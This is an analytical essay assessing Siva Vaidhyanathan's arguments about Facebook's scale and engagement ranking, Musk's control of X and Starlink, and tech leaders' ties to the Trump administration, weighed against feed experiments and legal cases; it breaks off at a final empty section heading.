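# Siva Vaidhyanathan on concentrated tech power, tech billionaires and democracy

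## Why very large platforms damage democracy, according to Vaidhyanathan

Siva Vaidhyanathan is an American media scholar known mainly for two books about the power of technology companies: *The Googlization of Everything* (2011), on Google, and *Antisocial Media* (2018), on Facebook. He is the Robertson Professor of Modern Media Studies at the University of Virginia, where he directs the Center for Media and Citizenship. According to the university's *Siva Vaidhyanathan* page, he spent five years as a journalist before taking a doctorate in American studies, writes a regular column for *The Guardian*, and is now working on a three-volume study of the consequences of artificial intelligence. He has recently also written about Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, but he developed his case against very large platforms through his work on Facebook.

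Antitrust law prohibits monopolizing and mergers that reduce competition, and its strongest remedy is breaking up a company. In US antitrust law, a monopoly is lasting power over prices or competitors in a defined market. Scale is the number of people, languages and countries that one service covers, whether or not it has competitors. Engagement ranking orders posts by the clicks, shares and comments that software predicts they will get.

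In a 2018 interview with ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition, Vaidhyanathan argued that nobody, including the owner, can govern a service with billions of users in scores of languages. He said that such a service ranks posts by engagement, so those that stir strong feelings spread furthest. It also sells cheap, precisely targeted advertising, which carries propaganda unseen and takes revenue that local newspapers depended on. In a 2021 essay for The New Republic, he argued that democracy needs citizens who can reason together and losers who accept defeat, and that these services weaken both, whichever party benefits.

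### Too big to govern

At the time of the interview, Facebook had 2.2 billion users and almost 200 active languages. Vaidhyanathan thought it had been too big to manage since it passed one billion users. The company could not keep track of the many thousands of outside developers who had built applications on it and taken data from it. It also could not build software to interpret conversations in context in all those languages, or find and protect human screeners in countries whose governments might want to silence them.

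Vaidhyanathan uses Myanmar as an example. At the time, Facebook was looking for Burmese speakers to identify propaganda against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority and the target of ethnic cleansing. Most of the Buddhist majority, he said, supported the violence. The company could recruit from a population hostile to the people it meant to protect, or it could endanger dissidents by recruiting them when the government already mistrusted them. Software does not solve this problem, because somebody has to build it and decide what counts as hatred. He added that people in places such as Myanmar also have few independent news sources against which to check a rumor.

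Part of this argument is out of date. In 2018 he called it impossible to build machine-learning systems that could interpret so many cultures, but language models have since changed what is feasible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used them to sort the feeds of thousands of Americans in real time by qualities as subtle as whether a post challenges a political stereotype. His point about staffing holds up much better, because it concerns whose judgment to trust and who bears the risk. The staffing problem also has little to do with the total number of users. A company a tenth the size, operating in the same countries, would face the same choice in Myanmar with less money to spend on it.

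### Strong feeling and cheap advertising

Engagement ranking promotes whatever draws reactions, including both baby pictures and calls for mass slaughter. Vaidhyanathan doubts that anyone at Facebook intended this result. He told ProMarket that the service "was designed for a better species than ours." He also points to a change that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, ordered in 2017. Since then, the service has steered people toward groups built around particular interests and causes, some of which harbor conspiracy theories or white supremacy.

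The descriptive half of this argument is well supported. Stray and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that sensational, moralizing and insulting posts draw more engagement, as do posts hostile to the other political side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together pushed audiences apart and toward more extreme material. It is much harder to settle whether regularly seeing such posts changes what people believe.

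Vaidhyanathan has two complaints about advertising on Facebook. The first is that it makes candidates less accountable, because two people in the same house can receive contradictory messages from the same candidate, and no rival or reporter sees both. A 2018 review of *Antisocial Media* in The New York Review of Books describes how Donald Trump's 2016 campaign matched voter lists to Facebook accounts and sent messages to groups of as few as twenty people, including messages meant to keep Haitian-Americans in Florida from voting for Hillary Clinton. His second complaint is that local papers lose revenue when advertisers such as car dealers move their budgets to Facebook.

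According to Stray and colleagues, an experiment that removed political advertising from people's feeds before the 2020 election found no effect on their attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that ads work as mass persuasion. It has little bearing on the complaint about accountability, since contradictory promises are a problem even when nobody believes them, and no bearing on the complaint about newspapers.

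### Motivation, deliberation and the losing side

In the New Republic essay, Vaidhyanathan calls Facebook perhaps the greatest tool for motivation ever made and perhaps the worst threat to deliberation. Motivation means getting like-minded people to join, give, march or vote. Deliberation means citizens reasoning together about shared problems from a common set of facts. A democracy needs both. It also needs the losing side to trust the result and compete again under similar rules, which is why he has little patience with arguments over which party Facebook helps.

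The New York Review of Books notes that Vaidhyanathan is a disciple of Neil Postman, the critic who warned in the television age that entertainment would displace civic life. Vaidhyanathan applies this idea to Facebook, which he sees as a "pleasure machine" that trains people to value belonging over truth. In his account, the harm comes less from any single post than from years of noise, in which people gradually lose the ability to tell what is true, whom to trust and how to argue soberly with strangers. He calls it too easy to say that Facebook caused the trouble, and describes a circuit in which rumors pass between message boards, Twitter, Fox News, Russian state television and Facebook, with Facebook speeding them up.

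Much of the essay attacks a piece of evidence that many of Facebook's critics loved. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology reporter, ran a Twitter account that posted a daily list of the ten best-performing links on Facebook in the United States. On one Friday in November 2020, seven of the ten came from Trump, the evangelist Franklin Graham and the right-wing commentator Dan Bongino. Reporters took these lists as proof that Facebook favored the right.

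Vaidhyanathan objects that a ranking of the top ten Facebook posts, without a denominator, doesn't show how many people saw them. Similarly, the ten tallest buildings in Washington are all short by New York standards. If millions of posts go up every minute, the top ten might together have reached a tiny share of the audience. The list also left out private groups and direct messages. Nor does reach amount to influence, since plenty of people share a Trump video to mock it. The list covered only one country, which had about 230 million of Facebook's 2.7 billion users at the time.

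This is a good argument, and Nyhan, Settle and colleagues later supplied part of the missing denominator. Their 2023 paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that political content made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw in the summer of 2020, and news made up 6.7%.

But the essay's boldest claim looks weak by the same standard. Vaidhyanathan writes that Facebook works better for authoritarian, racist and conspiratorial content, and he lists leaders who learned to exploit it, including Narendra Modi, Rodrigo Duterte and Jair Bolsonaro. The list leaves out the would-be strongmen who campaigned on Facebook and lost, and the ordinary democrats who campaigned there and won. Joe Biden won in 2020 after spending nearly as much on Facebook advertising as Trump did, as the essay itself mentions.

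### Would three smaller Facebooks do the same harm?

Vaidhyanathan argues in the 2021 essay that splitting Facebook into three would create "three dangerous social media services instead of one." In 2018, according to The New York Review of Books, the messaging service WhatsApp had 1.5 billion users, Facebook Messenger 1.3 billion and the photo-sharing service Instagram 1 billion. He dates Facebook's unmanageability to its first billion users, so by that standard each service would be unmanageable from the start. Each would still need staff in Myanmar. A service that relied on advertising would still have a reason to rank content by engagement, and might do so more aggressively because it would be competing with the others for attention.

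A split would reduce the harms of monopoly. Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket that someone who leaves Facebook for Instagram has only moved "from Facebook A to Facebook B", and that advertisers are in the same position. Separate owners would give both groups somewhere else to go, and each company would hold a smaller pool of data about everyone. But the failures of moderation and the flood of emotional content come from scale and ranking, so they would largely persist under competition. I think people who cite Vaidhyanathan for the view that Facebook's main fault is a lack of rivals are relying on the weaker half of his argument.

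### The 2020 experiments

During the 2020 presidential campaign, the company now called Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting American users. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. (Stroud also co-founded Civic Signals, a project to design more civil online spaces that Vaidhyanathan singles out for praise in his essay.) Meta could not block the findings. However, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

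In the most direct test of engagement ranking, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others on the normal one for three months. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton University, 2023). People's use of the services changed a great deal. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants on the normal feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent only 37% more.

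Removing engagement ranking also changed the content people saw, in a way that only partly supports Vaidhyanathan's argument. Uncivil posts, about 3.2% of Facebook feeds, fell by 43%, as he would expect, though they did not fall on Instagram. But posts from untrustworthy sources, about 2.6% of Facebook feeds, rose by 68.8%.

The comparison behind the second number makes Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it normally is, because Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures after the election against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed that these measures cut misinformation in the group on the normal feed.

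Guess and colleagues found that none of this significantly changed people's political knowledge, how far apart they stood on issues, or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other.

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 participants, the share of such posts was 53.7% in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight measures of attitude the researchers had fixed in advance, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. Some of the questions are relevant to Vaidhyanathan's argument because they covered election misconduct, the electoral system and respect for election norms, and were sent out in November and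 December 2020, while Trump was refusing to concede. This is about as close as an experiment has come to testing whether changing the feed affects losers' acceptance of the result.

In a third experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Political news in the feeds fell by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. Polarization did not change, and participants knew less about the news. This suggests that viral sharing does not only harm deliberation, since people had learned much of their news from reshared posts.

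Other results from the project fit Vaidhyanathan's argument better. The researchers found that conservatives and liberals largely saw different political news links, which makes a common set of facts harder to establish. In a summary of that work, Iyer attributes some of the separation to the ranking. The team also had some users deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Those users took less part in politics, and the drop was mostly in online activity. This fits Vaidhyanathan's picture of Facebook as a tool of motivation.

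### A longer test in 2024

The null results are no longer the only evidence. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues had 9,386 American desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. One group kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives designed to promote constructive posts, add reliable news or surface material that both parties' supporters would value.

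Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years over its long rise in the United States. Two of the alternatives each had a significant effect on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other inserted stories from 95 vetted news outlets. General trust in other people rose slightly. News knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online.

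So ranking has a small effect on hostility, in the direction Vaidhyanathan says. The result does not contradict the 2020 work, because an effect of 0.027 is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not exclude. We cannot tell from it how much of the change was due to Facebook, since the extension altered all three services at once. Stray and colleagues expect a change by the platforms themselves to have a larger effect, because it would reach phones and would alter what politicians and other popular accounts choose to post. That is plausible, but they could not measure it with their study design.

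### Months against years

The null results may not count against Vaidhyanathan's argument, because he describes corrosion over many years and the study covered only three months. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture "cumulative effects over years." They did check whether people who had joined Facebook earlier responded differently, and found no difference. This is only weak evidence against long-term corrosion, because it shows how long-time users reacted to a brief change and gives little information about how the preceding decade had affected them.

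Turning off a ranked feed may also fail to undo the effects of turning it on. In a seven-week experiment on X, summarized in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues found that moving people from a chronological to a ranked feed shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, while moving others the opposite way had no comparable effect. People had followed conservative activists while on the ranked feed, and they kept following them afterward. Most of the 2020 experiments took something away from people who had already used Facebook for years. Researchers who add political content instead can find changes in people's politics within months. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that young adults paid to keep up with progressive-minded video creators during the 2024 campaign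 moved left on policy and became more politically engaged.

Feed experiments also have a deeper problem that running them for longer would not fix. They compare people who live in the same country in the same year. If Facebook's advertising business has forced the local newspaper to close, both the treated group and the control group have lost it, so comparing them does not reveal the harm. The comparison also misses the effect of politicians who have learned to write for outrage, since both groups are exposed to them. Iyer notes that even people given a chronological feed saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was still ranking.

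If the harm falls on everyone equally, feed experiments can't refute the theory, but they can't confirm it either. Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket in 2018 that he would be delighted if, in three to five years, somebody could show that he had been wrong about everything. The papers published in 2023 did not show that, but they are strong evidence against the cruder claim that a few months of ranked posts make a person markedly more hostile or more willing to reject an election. Testing the claim about a shared public forum would require comparing whole towns or countries before and after the service arrived.

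It would also need data from other countries. Vaidhyanathan faulted the top-ten list for covering only the United States, which has less than a tenth of Facebook's users. Every experiment described here has the same limit, whether its result supports his argument or weakens it, and Nyhan and colleagues call replication abroad essential. Vaidhyanathan thinks Facebook did some of its worst damage in Myanmar, which had very few other sources of news, while the United States still has many.

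## Elon Musk, Twitter and satellite internet

In April 2022 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter had a few hundred million users while Facebook had billions, so Vaidhyanathan's objections to scale barely applied to it, and the worry was Musk's personal control. Musk called Twitter a digital town square. *2 years in, Trump surrogate Elon Musk has remade X* (Bond and Allyn, 2024) reports that he also said Twitter had to be politically neutral to deserve public trust, which to him meant upsetting the far right and the far left equally.

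In *Elon Musk doesn't understand free speech*, a Guardian column from the same week, Vaidhyanathan (2022) described Twitter as a commercial space, more like a shop or a radio station than a town square. A shopkeeper can throw out someone who screams at other customers without violating anyone's constitutional rights. Moderation, meaning the removal or demotion of posts and accounts, is therefore lawful. He also thinks it is necessary, because trolling silences other speakers.

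That last point is a strong objection to Musk's definition of free speech. He wrote in the same week that he meant whatever the law permits, and US law permits a great deal of abuse short of threats. Some of the people abused on a service run to that standard would leave and no longer speak there.

### An owner who takes sides

The right to moderate also protects an owner who adjusts the feed to favor a candidate. Two Supreme Court cases show how far that protection goes.

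In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites open to minors. Justice Anthony Kennedy described such sites as "the modern public square", a phrase often cited by people who think Twitter has a duty to let everyone speak. But the case concerned a state government keeping people off websites. Facebook's own rules also banned convicted sex offenders, and the ruling did not affect that ban. Vaidhyanathan's column is consistent with the ruling, whether or not one accepts Kennedy's metaphor.

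*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) bears more directly on Musk. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely because Republicans there believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained in the majority opinion that a company engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own standards. A state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers.

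Texas lost that argument when it wanted better treatment for conservatives, and a state that wanted better treatment for Democrats on Musk's service would lose it for the same reason. Even if Musk ordered his engineers to put one candidate's posts at the top of every feed, a law requiring neutrality would probably fail. Anyone who objects has to argue from the damage to democracy, because the owner has a right to moderate and no duty to be fair.

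Vaidhyanathan's comparison with radio is awkward because US law has gone further in requiring fairness from broadcasters than from the owners of any other medium. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could require stations to air contrasting views because frequencies are scarce. Regulators dropped that rule in 1987, but a station that gives airtime to one candidate must still offer the same opportunity to opponents, with exceptions for news programs. The owner of a radio station therefore has less freedom to help a candidate than the owner of a social media service.

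Kagan also wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave, without any standards of the company's own. Feeds ranked purely by engagement might fit that description. So an owner who deliberately promotes a candidate may have stronger constitutional protection than one who lets software rank posts only by the clicks they attract.

### Starlink and the three layers

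Vaidhyanathan (2023) argued in *Elon Musk’s Real Threat to Democracy Isn’t What You Think*, a December essay for The Nation, that people were watching the wrong company. He located Musk's main power in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Its satellites fly in low orbit and connect to small receivers on the ground or on ships, planes and drones. They serve places without fiber, such as the interior of Australia, and places where war has made ordinary networks unreliable.

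He divides communication into three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which includes the cables, satellites and routers that carry internet traffic. A handful of companies such as Comcast, AT&T and Verizon control most of it in the United States. The middle layer is applications, where he sees Google and Meta as a duopoly that decides what counts as relevant, with TikTok as a possible challenger. The top layer is content. Publishers and broadcasters still compete there, but they have to tailor their work to the ranking software in the application layer.

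Vaidhyanathan argues that control matters most at the bottom layer, the internet connection, because it is the hardest for users to leave. People who dislike X (formerly Twitter) can switch to another application in a minute, but they can't replace the only fast connection in their district unless someone else has built a second one. Often nobody has, because networks are expensive to build. The company that provides the connection can also slow or cut off every application at once, or do so in only one region.

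He adds that such a company can monitor its users, though encryption of most web traffic now limits what it can see. An internet provider cannot read the messages, but it can usually see which services a customer connects to, when and from where. This matters for an army, which may need to hide its location more than anything else.

Governments have more legal room to constrain Musk at Starlink than at X, which gives Vaidhyanathan a further reason to look at satellite internet, though he does not mention it. *Moody* protects companies that compile speech into a feed, which a company that only carries traffic does not do. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected the claim that rules against blocking or slowing websites violated internet providers' freedom of speech. Satellite operators also need government licenses for their radio frequencies.

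In the essay, Vaidhyanathan counted more than 5,000 Starlink satellites serving more than 60 countries, with 42,000 planned. The service has since grown considerably, covering 164 countries and territories in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that Starlink had reached 170 markets. By the end of September it had 11,100 satellites and 13.6 million subscribers, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*.

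Even so, his phrase "stranglehold on the global Internet" overstates Starlink's scale. The world has roughly 1.5 billion fixed broadband subscriptions, so Starlink's share is below one percent. Comcast has about twice as many broadband customers in the United States as Starlink has worldwide. Musk told analysts in August that it was "not out of the question" for Starlink eventually to carry a majority of the world's internet traffic (Fortune, 2026). For now, Starlink's power comes from serving places and users that have no good substitute.

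Vaidhyanathan calls the crowding of low Earth orbit a "tragedy of the commons", but that is the wrong term, because it describes people ruining a resource that nobody owns. He is describing something closer to enclosure, in which one company occupies a shared resource first and charges everyone else. Rivals can still put up satellites, though. Eutelsat runs a smaller network than SpaceX's, and Amazon is building one. Both have bought launches on SpaceX rockets, so Musk's company has some power over its competitors as well as its customers.

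### The switch in Ukraine

Vaidhyanathan's main example is the war in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian civilians and soldiers came to depend on Starlink's satellite coverage. NATO governments and private donors paid for most of the receivers. The company limited the service with a geofence, a software boundary beyond which receivers get no connection. Musk refused to extend coverage into Russian-occupied territory, saying he did not want to take part in "a major act of war and conflict escalation".

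Musk turned down an urgent Ukrainian request to activate satellite internet coverage near Crimea, where it had not been on. The best-known version of the story, from Walter Isaacson's September 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly described him ordering engineers to switch off coverage there as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson corrected this within days, and Vaidhyanathan, writing three months later, gave the corrected version.

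Vaidhyanathan calls Musk's refusal a de facto acceptance of Russia's claims to Crimea and the Donbas, which is harsher than the episode supports. The United States had sanctions on Crimea, which Musk has cited as a reason for keeping the service off there, and a company could reasonably decline to help sink a fleet. It is more troubling that Ukraine had to ask a businessman for such help at all.

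Later reporting gives Vaidhyanathan a better example than the one he had. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive in the south, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Liza Brovko of the Ukrainian outlet Babel, summarizing the same investigation, writes that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones and artillery units lost their connections, and the cut disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, and the sources are unnamed.

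If the account is right, Musk cut off a service that soldiers were using in the middle of a battle, which is much harder to defend than declining to extend it. The episode also shows limits to the power Vaidhyanathan describes when he writes that Musk can directly shape the outcome of a major war on a whim. Ukraine suffered serious disruption, but Russian forces still withdrew from Kherson city that November.

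He also claims that nobody seems willing or able to hold Musk accountable. The Pentagon had confirmed in June 2023, before he wrote this, that it had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. A government that pays for a connection can demand terms and has some recourse if the company breaks them. Ukraine was using the service but was not the customer in that contract, so its own position remained weak.

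### Does a stock exchange restrain an owner?

Vaidhyanathan puts much of the blame on private ownership. Private companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, have fewer disclosure duties and no public shareholders. SpaceX was private in 2023, and Musk had taken Twitter private when he bought it. The heads of listed companies, by contrast, have to publish accounts and face investors. Pension funds and university endowments can press them about harms to democracy, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to expose bad accounting. Vaidhyanathan's examples of moguls who face these pressures are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brian Roberts of Comcast and Rupert Murdoch.

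They are poor examples. Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes, because he holds shares with ten votes each. Outside investors have repeatedly backed proposals to end this arrangement, and he has outvoted them every time. Roberts has a third of the votes at Comcast with a tiny fraction of its stock, and the Murdoch family has long controlled its companies through special voting shares. All three have to publish accounts, but other shareholders could not simply vote Zuckerberg out.

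SpaceX's listing on the Nasdaq in June 2026 was a test of the argument. Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, had acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX had acquired xAI in February 2026. X and Starlink, which Vaidhyanathan had treated as separate sources of power, now belong to one company that operates in both his bottom and middle layers.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the listing, shows that Musk would control the company. SpaceX offered about 556 million ordinary shares with one vote each, at an expected price of $135 per share. Musk's special shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. He would hold about 82.4% of all votes after the sale, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they acted together. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by one person from some of its governance rules, and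 SpaceX said it would use such exemptions.

It is also difficult for shareholders to take Musk to court. Before the listing, SpaceQ reported that Texas rules would require an investor to hold 3% of the stock, worth more than $50 billion, to sue. The statute applies that threshold to suits a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, typically against its directors. For other disputes, SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration and rule out class actions.

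Disclosure has improved, however, because SpaceX now has to publish quarterly results, which are the source of the latest subscriber and satellite counts. *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026) reports revenue of $14.6 billion and net income of $4.4 billion for the third quarter. Investors can also show displeasure by selling, and by early August the shares had lost about half their peak value, according to Fortune. A lower share price can make it more expensive for Musk to raise money, but it does not take away any of his votes.

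Tesla has one vote per share, and SpaceQ puts Musk's stake there at about 13%. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked for at least 25% of the votes and threatened to build his AI and robotics products elsewhere if he did not get them. Ordinary shareholders evidently do worry him when they can outvote him. The restraint that Vaidhyanathan attributes to public listing comes from both published accounts and votes that the founder can lose, and SpaceX has adopted only the published accounts. The essay also suggests that governments consider nationalizing services like Starlink, which would address control directly.

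### What X was still worth

Vaidhyanathan wrote in 2023 that almost none of Twitter's value remained, and that Musk had wrecked the service so badly that his decisions there had become a subject for comedy. He had a point about the commercial decline. X lost 16% of its users in Musk's first year. Bond and Allyn cite estimates that, by September 2024, daily users were 28% below their level before the purchase and the company was worth perhaps $9 billion.

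Musk nonetheless used X to support Donald Trump during the 2024 presidential campaign. He endorsed Trump in July, interviewed him live on X and promoted him to 202 million followers, while the service also suggested Musk's posts to people who did not follow him. He spread the false claim that Democrats were importing immigrants to vote illegally. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's chief election official, said that she and her staff received threats after Musk posted falsehoods about the state's voter rolls and called her a liar. Her account, in which posts by the service's owner set off the threats, fits the Guardian column's warning about harassment.

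It is unclear how much this helped Trump. Musk had also put $75 million into a group that turned out voters, so nobody can isolate X's effect from the election result. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook election official, told Bond and Allyn that his posts might not be changing minds, though she feared they could incite violence. Musk had told engineers to find ways to increase the reach of his own posts, but the reporters could not establish that he had done the same for pro-Trump posts in general. X had begun charging researchers for data that used to be free, and had sued groups that criticized it. A biased feed would be lawful under *Moody*, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

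The best evidence about the feed itself comes from the seven-week experiment on X reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it. In total, 4,965 people finished. X had no part in the study, unlike Meta in 2020.

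About three-quarters of participants had already been using the ranked feed. Among the 1,206 who had not, 25.2% of those moved to it thought that the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who were moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change.

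To see what the ranking promoted, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common in both, at roughly a third. The largest political difference was in posts from news organizations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists were more common in the ranked feed. This shift should worry Vaidhyanathan more than the partisan tilt, because his idea of deliberation depends heavily on a common set of facts.

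These results are hard to reconcile with the Nation essay's dismissal of X. A service can lose most of its market value and still influence the opinions of its remaining users. But the effects are modest, and they were found in a minority who had chosen the chronological feed and were somewhat older and better educated than other users. The effects also seem concentrated among Republicans and independents.

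The experiment is weaker evidence of Musk's own intentions. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's ranked feed already favored right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, six years before Musk bought the company. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so ordinary engagement ranking could explain some of the tilt. The researchers also finished the experiment about ten months before Musk endorsed Trump, and X could have changed the ranking at any point after that without telling anyone.

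## Tech executives, the Trump administration and AI investment

Besides posting on X in support of Trump in 2024, Musk spent about $290 million on Trump and the Republican Party in that election cycle, according to The Nation (2026). At Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Musk sat in front of the incoming cabinet with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The Intercept (2025) also lists Tim Cook of Apple, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok among the guests.

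In his December 2023 essay in the Nation, Vaidhyanathan calls Musk's SpaceX privately owned but "largely publicly funded", because most of its revenue came from contracts with national governments. He traces such ties between business and the state to the 1990s, when the United States used trade negotiations to ensure that private operators built most of the world's digital networks. American companies such as Cisco, Microsoft and Google came to dominate those networks. He considers the policy a colossal mistake because it put expansion far ahead of privacy, security and diversity of viewpoint. He also describes Musk as hostile to the idea that regulators, workers, investors or the public should have a say in his businesses.

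The claim about SpaceX's revenue is probably out of date. According to The Nation, the company received more than $6 billion in Space Force contracts in 2025, which is less than half its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The essay's account of Trump's backers is also dated. Vaidhyanathan noted that nearly all of Trump's best-known funders and advisers in 2016 and his first term came from private capital, and used this to show that private owners behave differently from the heads of listed companies. But Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple were all listed companies when their chief executives or founders attended the inauguration.

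### Donations and what followed

Meta gave $1 million to the 2025 inauguration after giving nothing in 2017 or 2021. Microsoft also gave $1 million, twice its earlier contributions. These figures come from an MSNBC segment transcribed by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. Angelo Carusone, the group's president, called the payments "the cost of entry" because Trump had made clear that he might use government power against companies and was open to deals. Later that year, *Tech's Love Affair with Trump Grows Stronger By the Day* (Barrett, 2025) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had sent representatives to a White House dinner for donors to Trump's new ballroom.

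The industry got much of what it wanted. On 23 July 2025, Trump presented an AI Action Plan that committed the government to helping companies build the largest AI infrastructure in the world and to promoting American AI abroad. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, describes the plan as leaving ethics and safety behind.

Tech donors got a sympathetic hearing from President Trump, but Congress did not give them everything they wanted. Companies would find it easier to deal with one federal policy than with fifty state laws, and in 2025 their allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026) reports that the White House was still pushing for a version of the ban in April 2026.

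### Musk and other investors in office

Musk gained more direct power than a donor usually has by becoming a government official. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump created on his first day by renaming the U.S. Digital Service. According to The Conversation, Musk was formally a "special government employee", a temporary position that let him keep running his companies. Federal criminal law bars such employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, is responsible for enforcing that law.

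*X / SpaceX*, a profile by the media advocacy group Free Press, lists several Trump administration decisions that affected Musk's businesses. The administration gutted the team that assesses the risks of self-driving cars, which matter a great deal to Tesla. Officials added xAI at the last moment to a list of firms competing for up to $200 million in federal contracts. The State Department planned to spend $400 million on armored Teslas, but dropped the plan after it became public. These decisions don't establish that Musk gave the orders, but they show why people usually want officials to give up such business interests, since outsiders can't tell a favor from an ordinary decision.

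The venture capitalist David Sacks also took office, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Glickman and colleagues write that he kept stakes in nearly 450 companies that stood to gain from his policies. He also co-chairs the president's science advisory council. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, the first appointees to that council were one scientist and twelve technology executives and venture capitalists.

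Musk left DOGE in May 2025 and quarreled publicly with Trump within days. Trump threatened to cancel his government contracts, yet SpaceX kept winning them. According to The Nation, this is because the military needs SpaceX's rockets, while Republicans need Musk's money and the reach of X. If so, Musk's position depended less on his office than on owning rockets the government could not easily replace. That supports Vaidhyanathan's view that infrastructure is the most important thing Musk controls.

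### Platforms and the president

X became an outlet for the administration after the election. Kate Conger of The New York Times, in *How X Is Benefiting as Musk Advises Trump*, reported that being a "powerful government mouthpiece" had helped the struggling service. While Musk was in government, conservatives also used X, which he owned, to reach him directly and influence federal policy, in effect lobbying him through their posts.

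On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before the inauguration, Zuckerberg's company Meta said it would end its fact-checking program and rely on users to flag misinformation, as X does. Zuckerberg's stated reason was that the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). Trump had threatened during the campaign to imprison Zuckerberg, and he answered "Probably" when a reporter asked that day whether such threats had led to the change.

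Zuckerberg may have meant what he said about censorship, and the First Amendment protects Meta's decision either way. But the episode poses a problem for Vaidhyanathan's 2023 argument that shareholders and regulators discipline the head of a listed company. Here the pressure came from a politician, and being publicly listed gave Meta no obvious protection. A company with billions of users may even be easier to threaten, because a hostile government can investigate so many of its products.

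### Who has power over whom?

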